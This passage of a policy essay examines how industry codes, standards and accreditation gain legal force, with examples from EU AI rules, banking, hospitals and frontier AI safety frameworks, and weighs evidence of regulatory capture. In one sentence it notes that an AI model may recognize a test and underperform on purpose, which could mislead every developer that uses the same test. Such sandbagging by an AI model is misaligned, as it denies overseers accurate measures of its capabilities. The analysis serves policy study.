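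The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose AI models, the kind that Forum members build. Developers have a code of practice instead. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies control the text of the Forum's documents, but they could only comment on the code. Industry groups still called it too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies, according to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

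The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including every Forum member except Meta, which declined to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories to the EU code of practice can show compliance with the AI Act by following the code, which the Commission has confirmed as adequate for that purpose. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They do not get a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonized standard can give. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties under the Act but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

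Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far above any penalty in the two state laws.

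The Commission enforces the Act, not the code. If a signatory skips an outside assessment that the code calls for, the Commission cannot fine it for that alone. But the Commission can ask how the company otherwise met its legal duty to assess and reduce the risks of its most advanced models, and the company can no longer give the easiest answer, that it followed the code. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

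### Examiners who expect the association's list

A bank examiner often has to judge something as broad as whether a bank manages its technology safely. A detailed list from an industry body makes this judgment easier, and banks soon learn which list their examiners are familiar with.

The Cyber Risk Institute's cyber profile offers a precedent. In August 2024 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates US bank examiners, announced that it would retire its own tool for assessing cyber risk a year later. It pointed banks to government resources and said they could also consider industry ones, including the Institute's profile, though it endorsed no particular tool. A bank that uses the profile can expect its examiner to recognize the format, so it has less to explain than a bank with its own system.

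The Institute's AI objectives could well gain legal force in the same way, since regulators took part in the project. Banks' lawyers have the same reasons to be cautious as the law firms that advise brokers to follow FINRA's suggestions.

This route has a formal limit. In 2021 the federal banking agencies adopted a rule confirming that even their own guidance lacks the force of law and that they do not bring enforcement actions for departures from it. An association's list can hardly have more legal force than the agencies' guidance. But examiners exert most of their influence before any enforcement action, through confidential questions, criticism and ratings. A bank may find it easier to complete the list than to argue, and outsiders cannot see how often this happens.

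### Broken promises as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company had no duty to make the claim.

In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges, including one that it had misrepresented its compliance with a trade association's code. The association, the Network Advertising Initiative, could not have imposed such a penalty itself. Its code required members, including Google, to disclose how they collected and used data. According to the FTC, Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, but tracked them anyway. Google did not admit the violation.

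The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deception, the agency can usually obtain only an order governing the company's future conduct. State attorneys general may have stronger remedies under their own consumer protection laws.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act remove some of these obstacles for frontier AI. They prohibit a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, and the attorney general does not have to show that any consumer relied on the statements. Statements are exempt only if they were both reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who sincerely claimed compliance but never checked whether the safety team had run the promised tests would therefore have a poor defense.

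Vague promises carry much less legal risk. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over the company's published ethics code, which its chief executive had broken. The court reasoned partly that the code expressed aspirations, not facts. A court would probably treat "We are committed to responsible AI" the same way, whereas investigators can check a statement such as "An outside assessor repeats our decisive tests before every release." The Forum's advice to use outside assessments "where appropriate" is closer to the vague statement, so a member that endorses it takes on little legal risk.

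### Industry custom and negligence

If an AI system causes harm, the victim may sue the developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Courts in the United States accept industry custom, and often written industry standards, as evidence of what was reasonable, but they do not treat custom as conclusive.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, a storm sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the US east coast. Working radio receivers would have let the tugs' captains hear the forecast and take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed industry practice. The federal appeals court still held it liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry might be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

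In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. A firm is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the loss.

Suppose an extra outside test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected saving is 0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million, so a court could find a developer negligent for skipping the test even if no competitor ran it. But nobody knows such probabilities accurately for frontier AI, so judges and juries are likely to rely more on what the industry does.

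A developer that followed a Forum report therefore has evidence of care, and one that ignored it has to explain why. The RAISE Act does not let victims sue under the Act itself, but it leaves their rights under other law intact, so a plaintiff could still cite the developer's framework and its competitors' practices in an ordinary negligence case.

The association may be liable as well. In 1984 William Snyder received a transfusion of HIV-infected blood. The blood bank had followed the standards of the American Association of Blood Banks, which did not yet require an indirect test that was available for identifying risky donations. A jury found the association 30% responsible, and New Jersey's highest court upheld the verdict in 1996. Courts in other states have often been less willing to hold standard-setters liable, but the case gives an association some reason to fear setting a standard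 that is too weak.

Negligence law works only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to the developer. If a criminal used several AI models and ordinary search engines to plan an attack, it might be impossible to prove that one company's missing safeguard caused the harm.

### Accreditation of hospitals

A private checklist can become nearly unavoidable, as in the case of US hospitals. To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, a hospital must meet federal conditions. It can show this by passing a government inspection or by obtaining accreditation from a private body that the government has approved. The largest such body is the Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits and certifies more than 20,000 health care organizations.

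In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure for AI
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuous monitoring of quality
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
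- training for staff

For a tool that flags patients at risk of sepsis, a hospital would check the tool's accuracy on its own patients, keep monitoring it after launch, and tell staff about its limits.

The guidance is voluntary, and the two organizations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. An element of the guidance would become a requirement for accredited hospitals if the Joint Commission moved it into its accreditation standards. The government requires those standards to be at least as strict as its own, but an accreditor may require more. Surveyors could then inspect how a hospital monitors AI before any federal agency had written a rule about it.

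The Joint Commission cannot demand too much, because a hospital that objected could switch to another accreditor or ask for a government inspection. It also earns fees from the hospitals it inspects. The evidence that accreditation improves care is fairly weak. In a 2018 *BMJ* study of about 4,400 US hospitals, Lam and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in patients' death rates between accredited hospitals and those inspected by state agencies. An AI requirement could spread quickly through this system without making patients much safer.

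### Legal wording that no legislature approved

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will fix any jailbreak within seven days if the current version of the Forum's jailbreak scale rates it critical. From January 1, New York's attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer took ten days. If the Forum later changed the scoring so that the same jailbreak rated only high, the seven-day deadline would no longer apply to it. The Forum could make that change without a vote by legislators or approval from a state official.

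The EU has a partial safeguard against this. The Commission reviews a finished standard and cites a dated edition, such as EN 18286:2026, so a committee cannot change the standard's legal effect just by revising the text. Still, the European Parliament voted only on the AI Act, not on the standard's clauses.

Officials can also read voluntary texts as closely as statutes. One measure in the code of practice tells developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission department in charge of digital policy, interprets the measure by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose, then turns the result into a detailed checklist for developers. Company lawyers now have to work out what each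 word requires, although the thirteen experts who chose the wording had no power to make law.

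## What common rules save and what they cost

From January 2027, a large AI developer will have to comply with rules in California, New York and the EU at once, and a large bank already answers to many more authorities. Much of what these authorities require overlaps. Harmonization gives firms a common rule in place of several differing rules on the same matter, or a table showing which rules match, so that they can do most of the work once.

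### The arithmetic of a shared table

Suppose M firms must each match their procedures to N sets of rules. Working alone, each firm reads every set, finds the internal procedures that cover it and fills the gaps, which makes M × N matching exercises in total. If an association instead makes a shared table that maps each set of rules to one common list, the work consists of N mappings by the association and one adoption of the list by each of the M firms.

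A plausible value for N is 15, the number of federal regulations under which a financial firm may have to report cyber incidents, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), an audit for the US Congress. If 1,000 banks each did their own matching for all 15, they would carry out 15,000 matching exercises. A shared table replaces these with 15 industry-wide mappings and 1,000 adoptions, one per bank. Suppose a matching exercise takes 40 hours, a mapping 400 and an adoption 80. The shared table then cuts the work from 600,000 hours to 86,000, or by about 86%.

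This assumes that all 15 regulations apply to every bank, ask for much the same things and rarely change. Above all, it assumes that regulators accept the table. Each regulator that accepts it saves the banks 40,000 hours. If only five of the 15 do, the saving shrinks to 19%, and if only two do, the banks spend slightly more time than they would without the table.

For frontier AI, the same numbers show no time saved. Six developers facing three legal regimes need 18 matching exercises, which take 720 hours, while the shared table would take 1,680. The table would save time only with more than 30 developers. Common rules for frontier AI therefore need another justification, such as letting outsiders compare companies or stopping a careless developer from undercutting a careful one.

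### The banks' cybersecurity profile

The best-documented case of an industry body harmonizing rules is the Cyber Risk Institute's cybersecurity profile for finance. In *Testimony of Christopher F. Feeney* (2017), a trade association executive told a Senate committee that nearly 30 new or proposed cyber rules, guidelines and tools had appeared since NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014. Many addressed the same topics in different words. For example, several regulators expected penetration testing, in which a firm has experts attack its systems, but each described it differently. The industry's coordinating council mapped a selection of these texts to NIST's framework and began to write a common list in February 2017.

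Version 1.0 of the FSSCC Cybersecurity Profile came out in 2018. According to industry slides on the website of CEMLA (2019), an association of Latin American central banks, it condensed more than 2,300 regulatory provisions into 277 questions, plus nine that sort firms into four tiers. Manatt's *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0* lists 277 questions for institutions of national importance, 262 and 186 for the next two tiers, and 133 for local institutions.

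Supporters of the profile cite the slides' claimed reduction of about 88%, which compares the number of provisions with the number of questions. They also cite the council's expectation that banks would answer 49% to 73% fewer questions, with the smallest banks gaining most. According to the software vendor CyberSaint, that range is relative to the federal examiners' voluntary assessment tool. Both figures come from the industry, and neither measures time. Many of the 2,300 provisions repeated one another, so banks were not doing 2,300 separate tasks. One broad question can also require as much evidence as the ten narrow provisions it replaced.

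The list has grown since then. The consultancy Elevate Consult describes the 2026 version as covering more than 3,500 regulatory expectations with 318 questions, 15% more than the largest banks answered in version 1.0. The smallest banks now have 208 questions, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services* (2026), a set of voluntary cybersecurity goals. That is 56% more than before, partly because the profile now also covers other technology risks. Their 73% reduction compared with the examiners' old tool would now be about 58%.

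### Which regulators accept it, and what banks gained

ABA Banking Journal (2021), published by the American Bankers Association, which helped write the profile, reported that the profile "is accepted by the regulatory community". New York's Department of Financial Services has gone furthest, recognizing the profile as an assessment tool that meets two sections of its cybersecurity regulation, the journal also reported. Federal regulators have been more reserved. A Federal Reserve official welcomed information in the profile's format but would not make the format mandatory, according to Manatt. The Richmond Fed (2025) hosted a session where the Cyber Risk Institute presented the profile to banks, but reminded them that the Federal Reserve endorses no particular tool. FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement*, which announced the retirement of the examiners' own tool, warns that such tools "are not examination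 programs" and that examiners may look at areas the tools don't cover.

A bank can therefore give a federal examiner its completed profile, but the examiner may still ask for anything else. In the arithmetic above, this is only partial acceptance, and later evidence on workload is consistent with that. Warren (2024), in *Testimony of Pat Warren*, reported a Bank Policy Institute survey in which large financial institutions could reuse only 30% of their examination documents with another regulator. Several firms' cyber teams spent more than 70% of their time on compliance. In 2017 Feeney had cited 40%, one security chief's estimate for himself and his team. The 40% and 70% figures are not comparable, and the burden might have grown faster without the profile, but six years after its launch there was little sign of a large saving.

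GAO, which has no stake in the profile, found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies and concluded that many of their reporting requirements were potentially duplicative. A table that matches the rules to one another cannot remove some of the differences. For example, a bank that must report a serious incident to its federal supervisor within 36 hours and to New York within 72 must still send two reports. Even Josh Magri of the Cyber Risk Institute said on a FinCyber Today podcast that complete harmonization was probably impossible, and he hoped instead that regulators would take a common approach.

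The industry's counts of questions are fairly trustworthy, because anyone can download the profile and check them. Its claims about time saved deserve more caution, because trade associations gathered the figures and presented them while asking for regulatory relief. Feeney wanted agencies to pause new cyber rules while they considered the profile. The description of his 40% figure has also changed, since FS-ISAC later presented the same number as a survey result. On the same page, FS-ISAC says the profile has thousands of users but gives no source. Time records from similar banks before and after adoption would show how much time the profile saves, but no independent study seems to have collected them.

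### How far frontier developers have converged

Frontier AI frameworks have much in common on the surface. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of their commitments take an "if-then" form, triggered when a model reaches a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. The last column of the table below marks the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

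| Element of the policy | Of 12 companies | Of the Forum's 6 members |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | 6 |
| Accountability | 12 | 6 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 6 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 6 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
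| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 6 |

METR counts an element as present even where the commitment is weak. For example, it counts Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind as all addressing when to halt development. Microsoft promised to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. NVIDIA mentioned only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", and Google DeepMind described when a risk would be acceptable without stating that it would otherwise stop.

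The conditions for halting deployment vary just as much. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeded its critical thresholds until the model had adequate safeguards. OpenAI let its leadership accept any remaining risk. xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. xAI's numerical limits are the easiest for an outsider to check, but a model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would still meet the honesty limit.

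Similar wording can also hide differences between companies' thresholds. Someone with basic scientific training is a "novice" in OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons and roughly a "medium-skilled actor" in Microsoft's. For cyber operations, OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much additional harm it would probably cause. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic listed cyber operations without setting a threshold in the policy METR reviewed, then dropped the category from the next major version in February 2026.

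The developers agree on what a framework should contain but much less on what it should require. Banks were in roughly the same position with penetration testing in 2017, except that regulators had written the differing rules they faced, whereas the developers wrote their own frameworks.

### The least willing member

When a common rule needs everyone's consent, the member that wants the least can decide what it contains. If all twelve companies had to agree, and each accepted only what was already in its own policy, the common rule would keep three of METR's nine elements. It would lose capability thresholds and every condition for halting. The policy of Naver, a South Korean company, would be enough to rule out security for model weights. A smaller group can agree on more, though its rule would apply only to its own members. The Forum's six members would keep eight elements and lose only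 the conditions for halting development, which Amazon's policy lacked.

The thresholds for automated AI research show how the level of a threshold falls. AI crosses Anthropic's threshold when it doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. It crosses OpenAI's when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. If "several" means three, both amount to 12 extra months of progress (24 − 12 for Anthropic and 15 − 3 for OpenAI). But OpenAI's version requires a much more powerful system, because the gain has to come faster. Google DeepMind's threshold requires only that progress accelerate "substantially".

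Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold compatible with all three and arrived at progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, which they call the "minimum common denominator". A developer whose AI made progress four times faster than trend would never cross this threshold, however long the acceleration lasted, but could cross Anthropic's within a year.

They reply that the common threshold is a floor, and any company may set a stricter one. A shared index of benchmark scores would also determine whether a company has crossed the threshold, so companies would no longer judge this for themselves. They argue that without a floor, careful companies face pressure to match the rival with the weakest rules anyway. This argument is convincing where the floor is higher than what some companies already do. The five-times rule would require little new of the three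 companies whose wording it combines, but it would add a threshold at Meta, whose framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks in December 2025. A floor can also lead stricter companies to relax their own rules, since they can point out that they still meet the common one.

### Thresholds that stop working

An early rule can also commit developers to a poor measure. Suppose they had agreed in 2024 to add safeguards once a model matched experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical virus research. Experts score about 22%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 52%, according to Anterola and colleagues, who conclude that an expert-level score no longer works as a trigger. If every leading model meets the threshold, developers can't use it to decide which ones need more protection.

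A threshold for computing power can fail in the opposite way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and will fall below both thresholds while being just as dangerous.

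One remedy is an expiry date, after which a rule lapses unless renewed. The examiners' own assessment tool, released in June 2015, had no expiry date, and the federal council eventually retired it rather than update it for newer government guidance. For the banks' profile, the drafters discussed revisions every two or three years. But if the 1,000 banks in the earlier example had to adopt each new version from scratch, each revision would take them another 80,000 hours.

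Expiry also helps a rule's opponents, because they only have to block its renewal. Expiry dates therefore suit specific tests and thresholds better than basic duties. For example, the score that triggers safeguards could lapse after 18 months, while the duty to test for biological risks stayed in force.

### The burden on small firms

A long list of requirements costs a small firm more in proportion to its size, because much of the work is the same whether it has 50 employees or 50,000. The usual response is to set tiers with fewer requirements for smaller firms, but the difference between tiers can shrink over time. In the first version of the banks' profile, the smallest institutions had 48% as many questions as the largest, and now they have 65%.

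The Treasury's August 2026 goals add two lighter levels for banks' suppliers, with 113 and 167 controls. One stated purpose is to avoid "heavier regulatory alternatives". The goals are voluntary and do not guarantee compliance with any law, but they describe what a bank may appropriately expect of its suppliers. A bank could require all 113 controls in its next contract with a small software company that no bank regulator has ever examined.

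For AI models, headcount is a poor basis for tiers, since a small company's model may be as dangerous as a large one's. Some frameworks base tiers on capability instead. Magic, a coding company, committed to a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models exceeded 50% on a programming benchmark. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that a model is below a threshold if it performs worse on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that an evaluation has definitively placed below that threshold. This spares a smaller developer expensive tests, but if the other company's evaluation was wrong, G42 repeats the mistake.

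### When everyone runs the same test

Common rules can spread a mistake to a whole industry. Suppose six developers each use a test with a 20% chance of missing a certain danger. If they use different tests that fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.2^6, or about 1 in 16,000, so at least one developer will almost certainly notice the danger and can warn the others. If they all use the same test, the chance that all six miss it is 20%.

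But using different tests has a drawback when one unprotected model is enough to cause a disaster. With six independent tests, the chance that at least one developer misses the danger is 1 − 0.8^6, or about 74%, compared with 20% for a common test. Although different tests are better for discovering a danger, a common test is better for making sure that no developer overlooks it, provided that it is as good as the tests it replaces.

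Tests of whether AI models could aid a biological attack already seem to share a gap. Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Most existing tests concentrate on the early stages, where knowledge is the main barrier, and none of the main indicators they reviewed specifically measures how much a model helps with delivery. They add that a model may recognize a test and perform below its real ability. If every developer relied on the same test, a model that did this could mislead them all.

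Developers could combine the two approaches by agreeing on one common test and each adding another of their own design. With the same 20% error rates, the chance that at least one developer misses the danger falls to about 15% (0.2 × 0.74), and the chance that all six do becomes negligible. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the developers' own tests as independent. Their safety teams read the same research and hire from the same few outside laboratories, so their tests are likely to share some gaps.

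## Who writes the rules, and the evidence of capture

Financial firms helped write the 230 control objectives for US finance, and six AI developers control the Frontier Model Forum. This involvement proves little about whether industry has captured the rules, because a committee full of company employees can produce a good standard, and bad standards can also come from regulators with no industry members.

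### What would count as proof

The modern theory of capture comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will spend heavily on politics, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not. He wanted researchers to infer a rule's real purpose from who gained and who lost by it.

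The trouble is that nearly every rule benefits someone. Banks gained from a shorter cybersecurity questionnaire, but their customers may have gained too if security staff spent the time saved on security. A researcher who looks for winners will always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter test. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a policy should:

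- state what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong
- show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Evidence that looks damning can fail this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" and could be useful to the railroads. The letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected, not what the Commission did, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss think that the old US controls on which airlines could enter the market come closest to passing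 the test, but they have doubts even about that case.

Defining the public interest is probably the hardest part. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulating general-purpose AI should achieve, and heard 14 different goals in 17 interviews (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). Preventing harm came up in 15 of them, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by the laws a legislature has passed. This makes the test workable, although lobbying may already have shaped those laws.

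Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule would bring the public $100 million in net benefits, and industry influence cuts this to $60 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If influence turned the benefit into a net loss, the capture would be strong, and the public would do better to abolish or completely replace the rule. Weak capture is a reason to repair the rule, though Stigler's followers often treated any capture as a reason to deregulate.

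The test for capture needs some adjustment for industry associations, because they have no public duty to neglect. The question of capture arises when a government adopts an association's code, accepts it as proof of compliance, or drops a stricter law because the code exists. An association that only writes a lenient code for its own members has not necessarily captured anything.

### How firms gain influence

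In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, mostly in the United States, including congressional staff, academics and think tank employees. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
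|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Companies offer their own safety policies as the starting point for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | University labs depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to famous executives |
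| Influence on the media | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles |

The experts disagreed about how much it mattered that staff moved between government and industry. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. Others thought such moves would become a serious problem only once there were rules to interpret, because companies would then compete to hire the people who had written them.

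These figures show which channels experts worried about but don't measure how well the channels worked. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most also worried more about weak or absent rules than about Stigler's classic case, in which large firms use strict rules to shut out small ones. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where training a model could cost a billion dollars.

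*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups when commenting on US government proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 of these documents. For comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. These results bear on one theory of information capture, which holds that companies swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. Trade associations cited laws and other legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, which may reflect a division of labor between the two.

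This is good evidence against a flood of citations, but weaker evidence against an information advantage. A company that describes tests of its own unreleased model has nobody to cite. It may also leave out the most valuable thing it knows, and counting sources would not reveal the omission. Tran and colleagues themselves point out that AI companies have large advantages outside the comment process, in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

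### Self-regulation that heads off a law

Firms can also head off a law by adopting a voluntary code. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a game in which firms move first and may adopt a code, and citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law. A campaign takes time and money, and the better the code, the less citizens would still gain from a law. Firms therefore regulate themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile for citizens.

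Suppose a law would spare the public $60 million of harm and cost firms $50 million, and citizens could secure it with a $25 million campaign. If firms do nothing, citizens campaign and end up $35 million better off. But firms can adopt a code that prevents $36 million of harm and costs them $20 million. A law would then prevent only another $24 million of harm, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public is $36 million better off instead of $35 million, and firms save $30 million.

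Both sides gain here because citizens know what the code achieves and the campaigners' interests match those of the whole public. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Harm the code must promise to prevent | Public's gain from the code | Public's gain from a law, after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $36 million | $36 million | $35 million |
| Firms keep half their promise and nobody notices | $36 million | $18 million | $35 million |
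| Campaigners bear only half the harm | $11 million | $11 million | $35 million |

In the last row, campaigners would gain $30 million from the law, so without a code they would pay for the campaign. A code that prevents $11 million of harm reduces their gain from a law to $24.5 million, so they no longer pay for it. AI policy resembles this case because a small number of advocacy groups pay for campaigns that would benefit almost everyone. The public also loses if legislators would have passed the law without a campaign, because it then gets $36 million of protection instead of $60 million.

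Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for the model in data on toxic chemicals. Toxic releases fell faster in US states with more members of conservation groups, as one would expect if firms were responding to the threat of regulation.

California passed SB 53 despite the developers' voluntary frameworks, and the law made such frameworks compulsory. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might like such a law because it costs them little to continue what they already do, while competitors have to spend money to catch up. The voluntary frameworks may still have prevented a stricter law, but nobody can know what California would have passed without them.

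### Counting seats in European standards-setting

For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources to find out who sits on JTC 21, the committee drafting the EU's AI standards. It found 143 people who said they took part, or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 55% represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 people came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

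The Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 experts, so the count missed at least 57. If the total was 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if all the missing people came from outside industry, to 68%, if they all came from industry. The group saw no reason to expect the count to be biased, but consultants have more reason than most people to advertise such work on LinkedIn. The Commission still acknowledged that industry had the majority, called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said civil society had more experts here than in work on other safety rules.

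The number of seats may understate the influence of the largest companies. Formal votes belong to national delegations, but a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert described how people from seven countries raised their hands to make much the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, although the rules required them to present their national committee's agreed position.

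None of this shows that a standard became weaker, but the dispute over quality management is more informative. According to an expert who sat on both the European committee and its international counterpart, large US technology companies pushed hard for the EU to use ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard treats risk as risk to the organization, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert said the international definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit.

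Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the AI Act provides a measure of the public interest, and the expert's account is evidence of intent and action. But the companies largely failed to move the policy as they wanted, because the committee went through the text line by line and the Commission insisted on a separate European standard. Their attempt still delayed the work by more than a year, and the shortage of finished standards later helped to postpone companies' legal duties. Some participants suspected that companies wanted the delay, but this is an inference, since an honest disagreement about definitions could have taken as long.

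### From one draft of the EU code to the next

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better documented. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. Developers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. About 350 other organizations had no access to these and joined large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft.

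The AI Act itself caused part of this imbalance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act gives model developers the leading role in drafting the code and everyone else a supporting one. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the Commission denied favoring the companies. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. Participants said the consultants organized meetings and summarized written comments. One of the consultants, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

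The most useful evidence concerns discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft each asked the drafters, in identical words, to make this assessment optional, and the third draft did. In the final version, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the specified systemic risks were weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Provisions on copyright also became softer. For example, the second draft called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets from other companies, while the third called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

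The intent, the action and the change in the text are well documented here. It is less certain that the text moved away from the public interest. The Disruptive Competition Project, which argued the industry's side, objected that the draft should be compared with the AI Act, not with an earlier draft, and that even the third draft went beyond the Act. The objection to the benchmark is fair, because a first draft can include excessive requirements. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports both sides, because it mentions fundamental rights but covers only risks specific to the most capable models.

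The cause is also uncertain. The independent experts may have found the companies' argument convincing, or they may have responded to the Commission's new promises of lighter regulation and US threats of tariffs over European digital rules. The campaigners also concentrated on requests that succeeded. A better study would list every participant's requests, record which were met in the next draft, and compare the success rates. Meta's refusal to sign the final code suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted.

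The last changes to the code of practice are harder to assess. In July 2025, members of the European Parliament protested against the "last-minute removal" of provisions on public transparency and the weakening of those on risk (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). Nine days earlier, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) had said that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access. The timing is suspicious, but we can't tell from it what the companies asked for.

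### Copied text and counted headlines

An EU rule on data centers comes closest to passing the whole test. Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope proposed identical amendments to make all information about individual data centers confidential, even if requested under the laws on access to documents and environmental information. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, the Commission copied the amendments into its legal act almost word for word. Those access laws provide a measure of the public interest, and the copied wording makes it very hard to believe that the Commission reached the same result independently. Microsoft could still argue that some of the information is a legitimate trade secret, but that would hardly justify keeping all of it secret.

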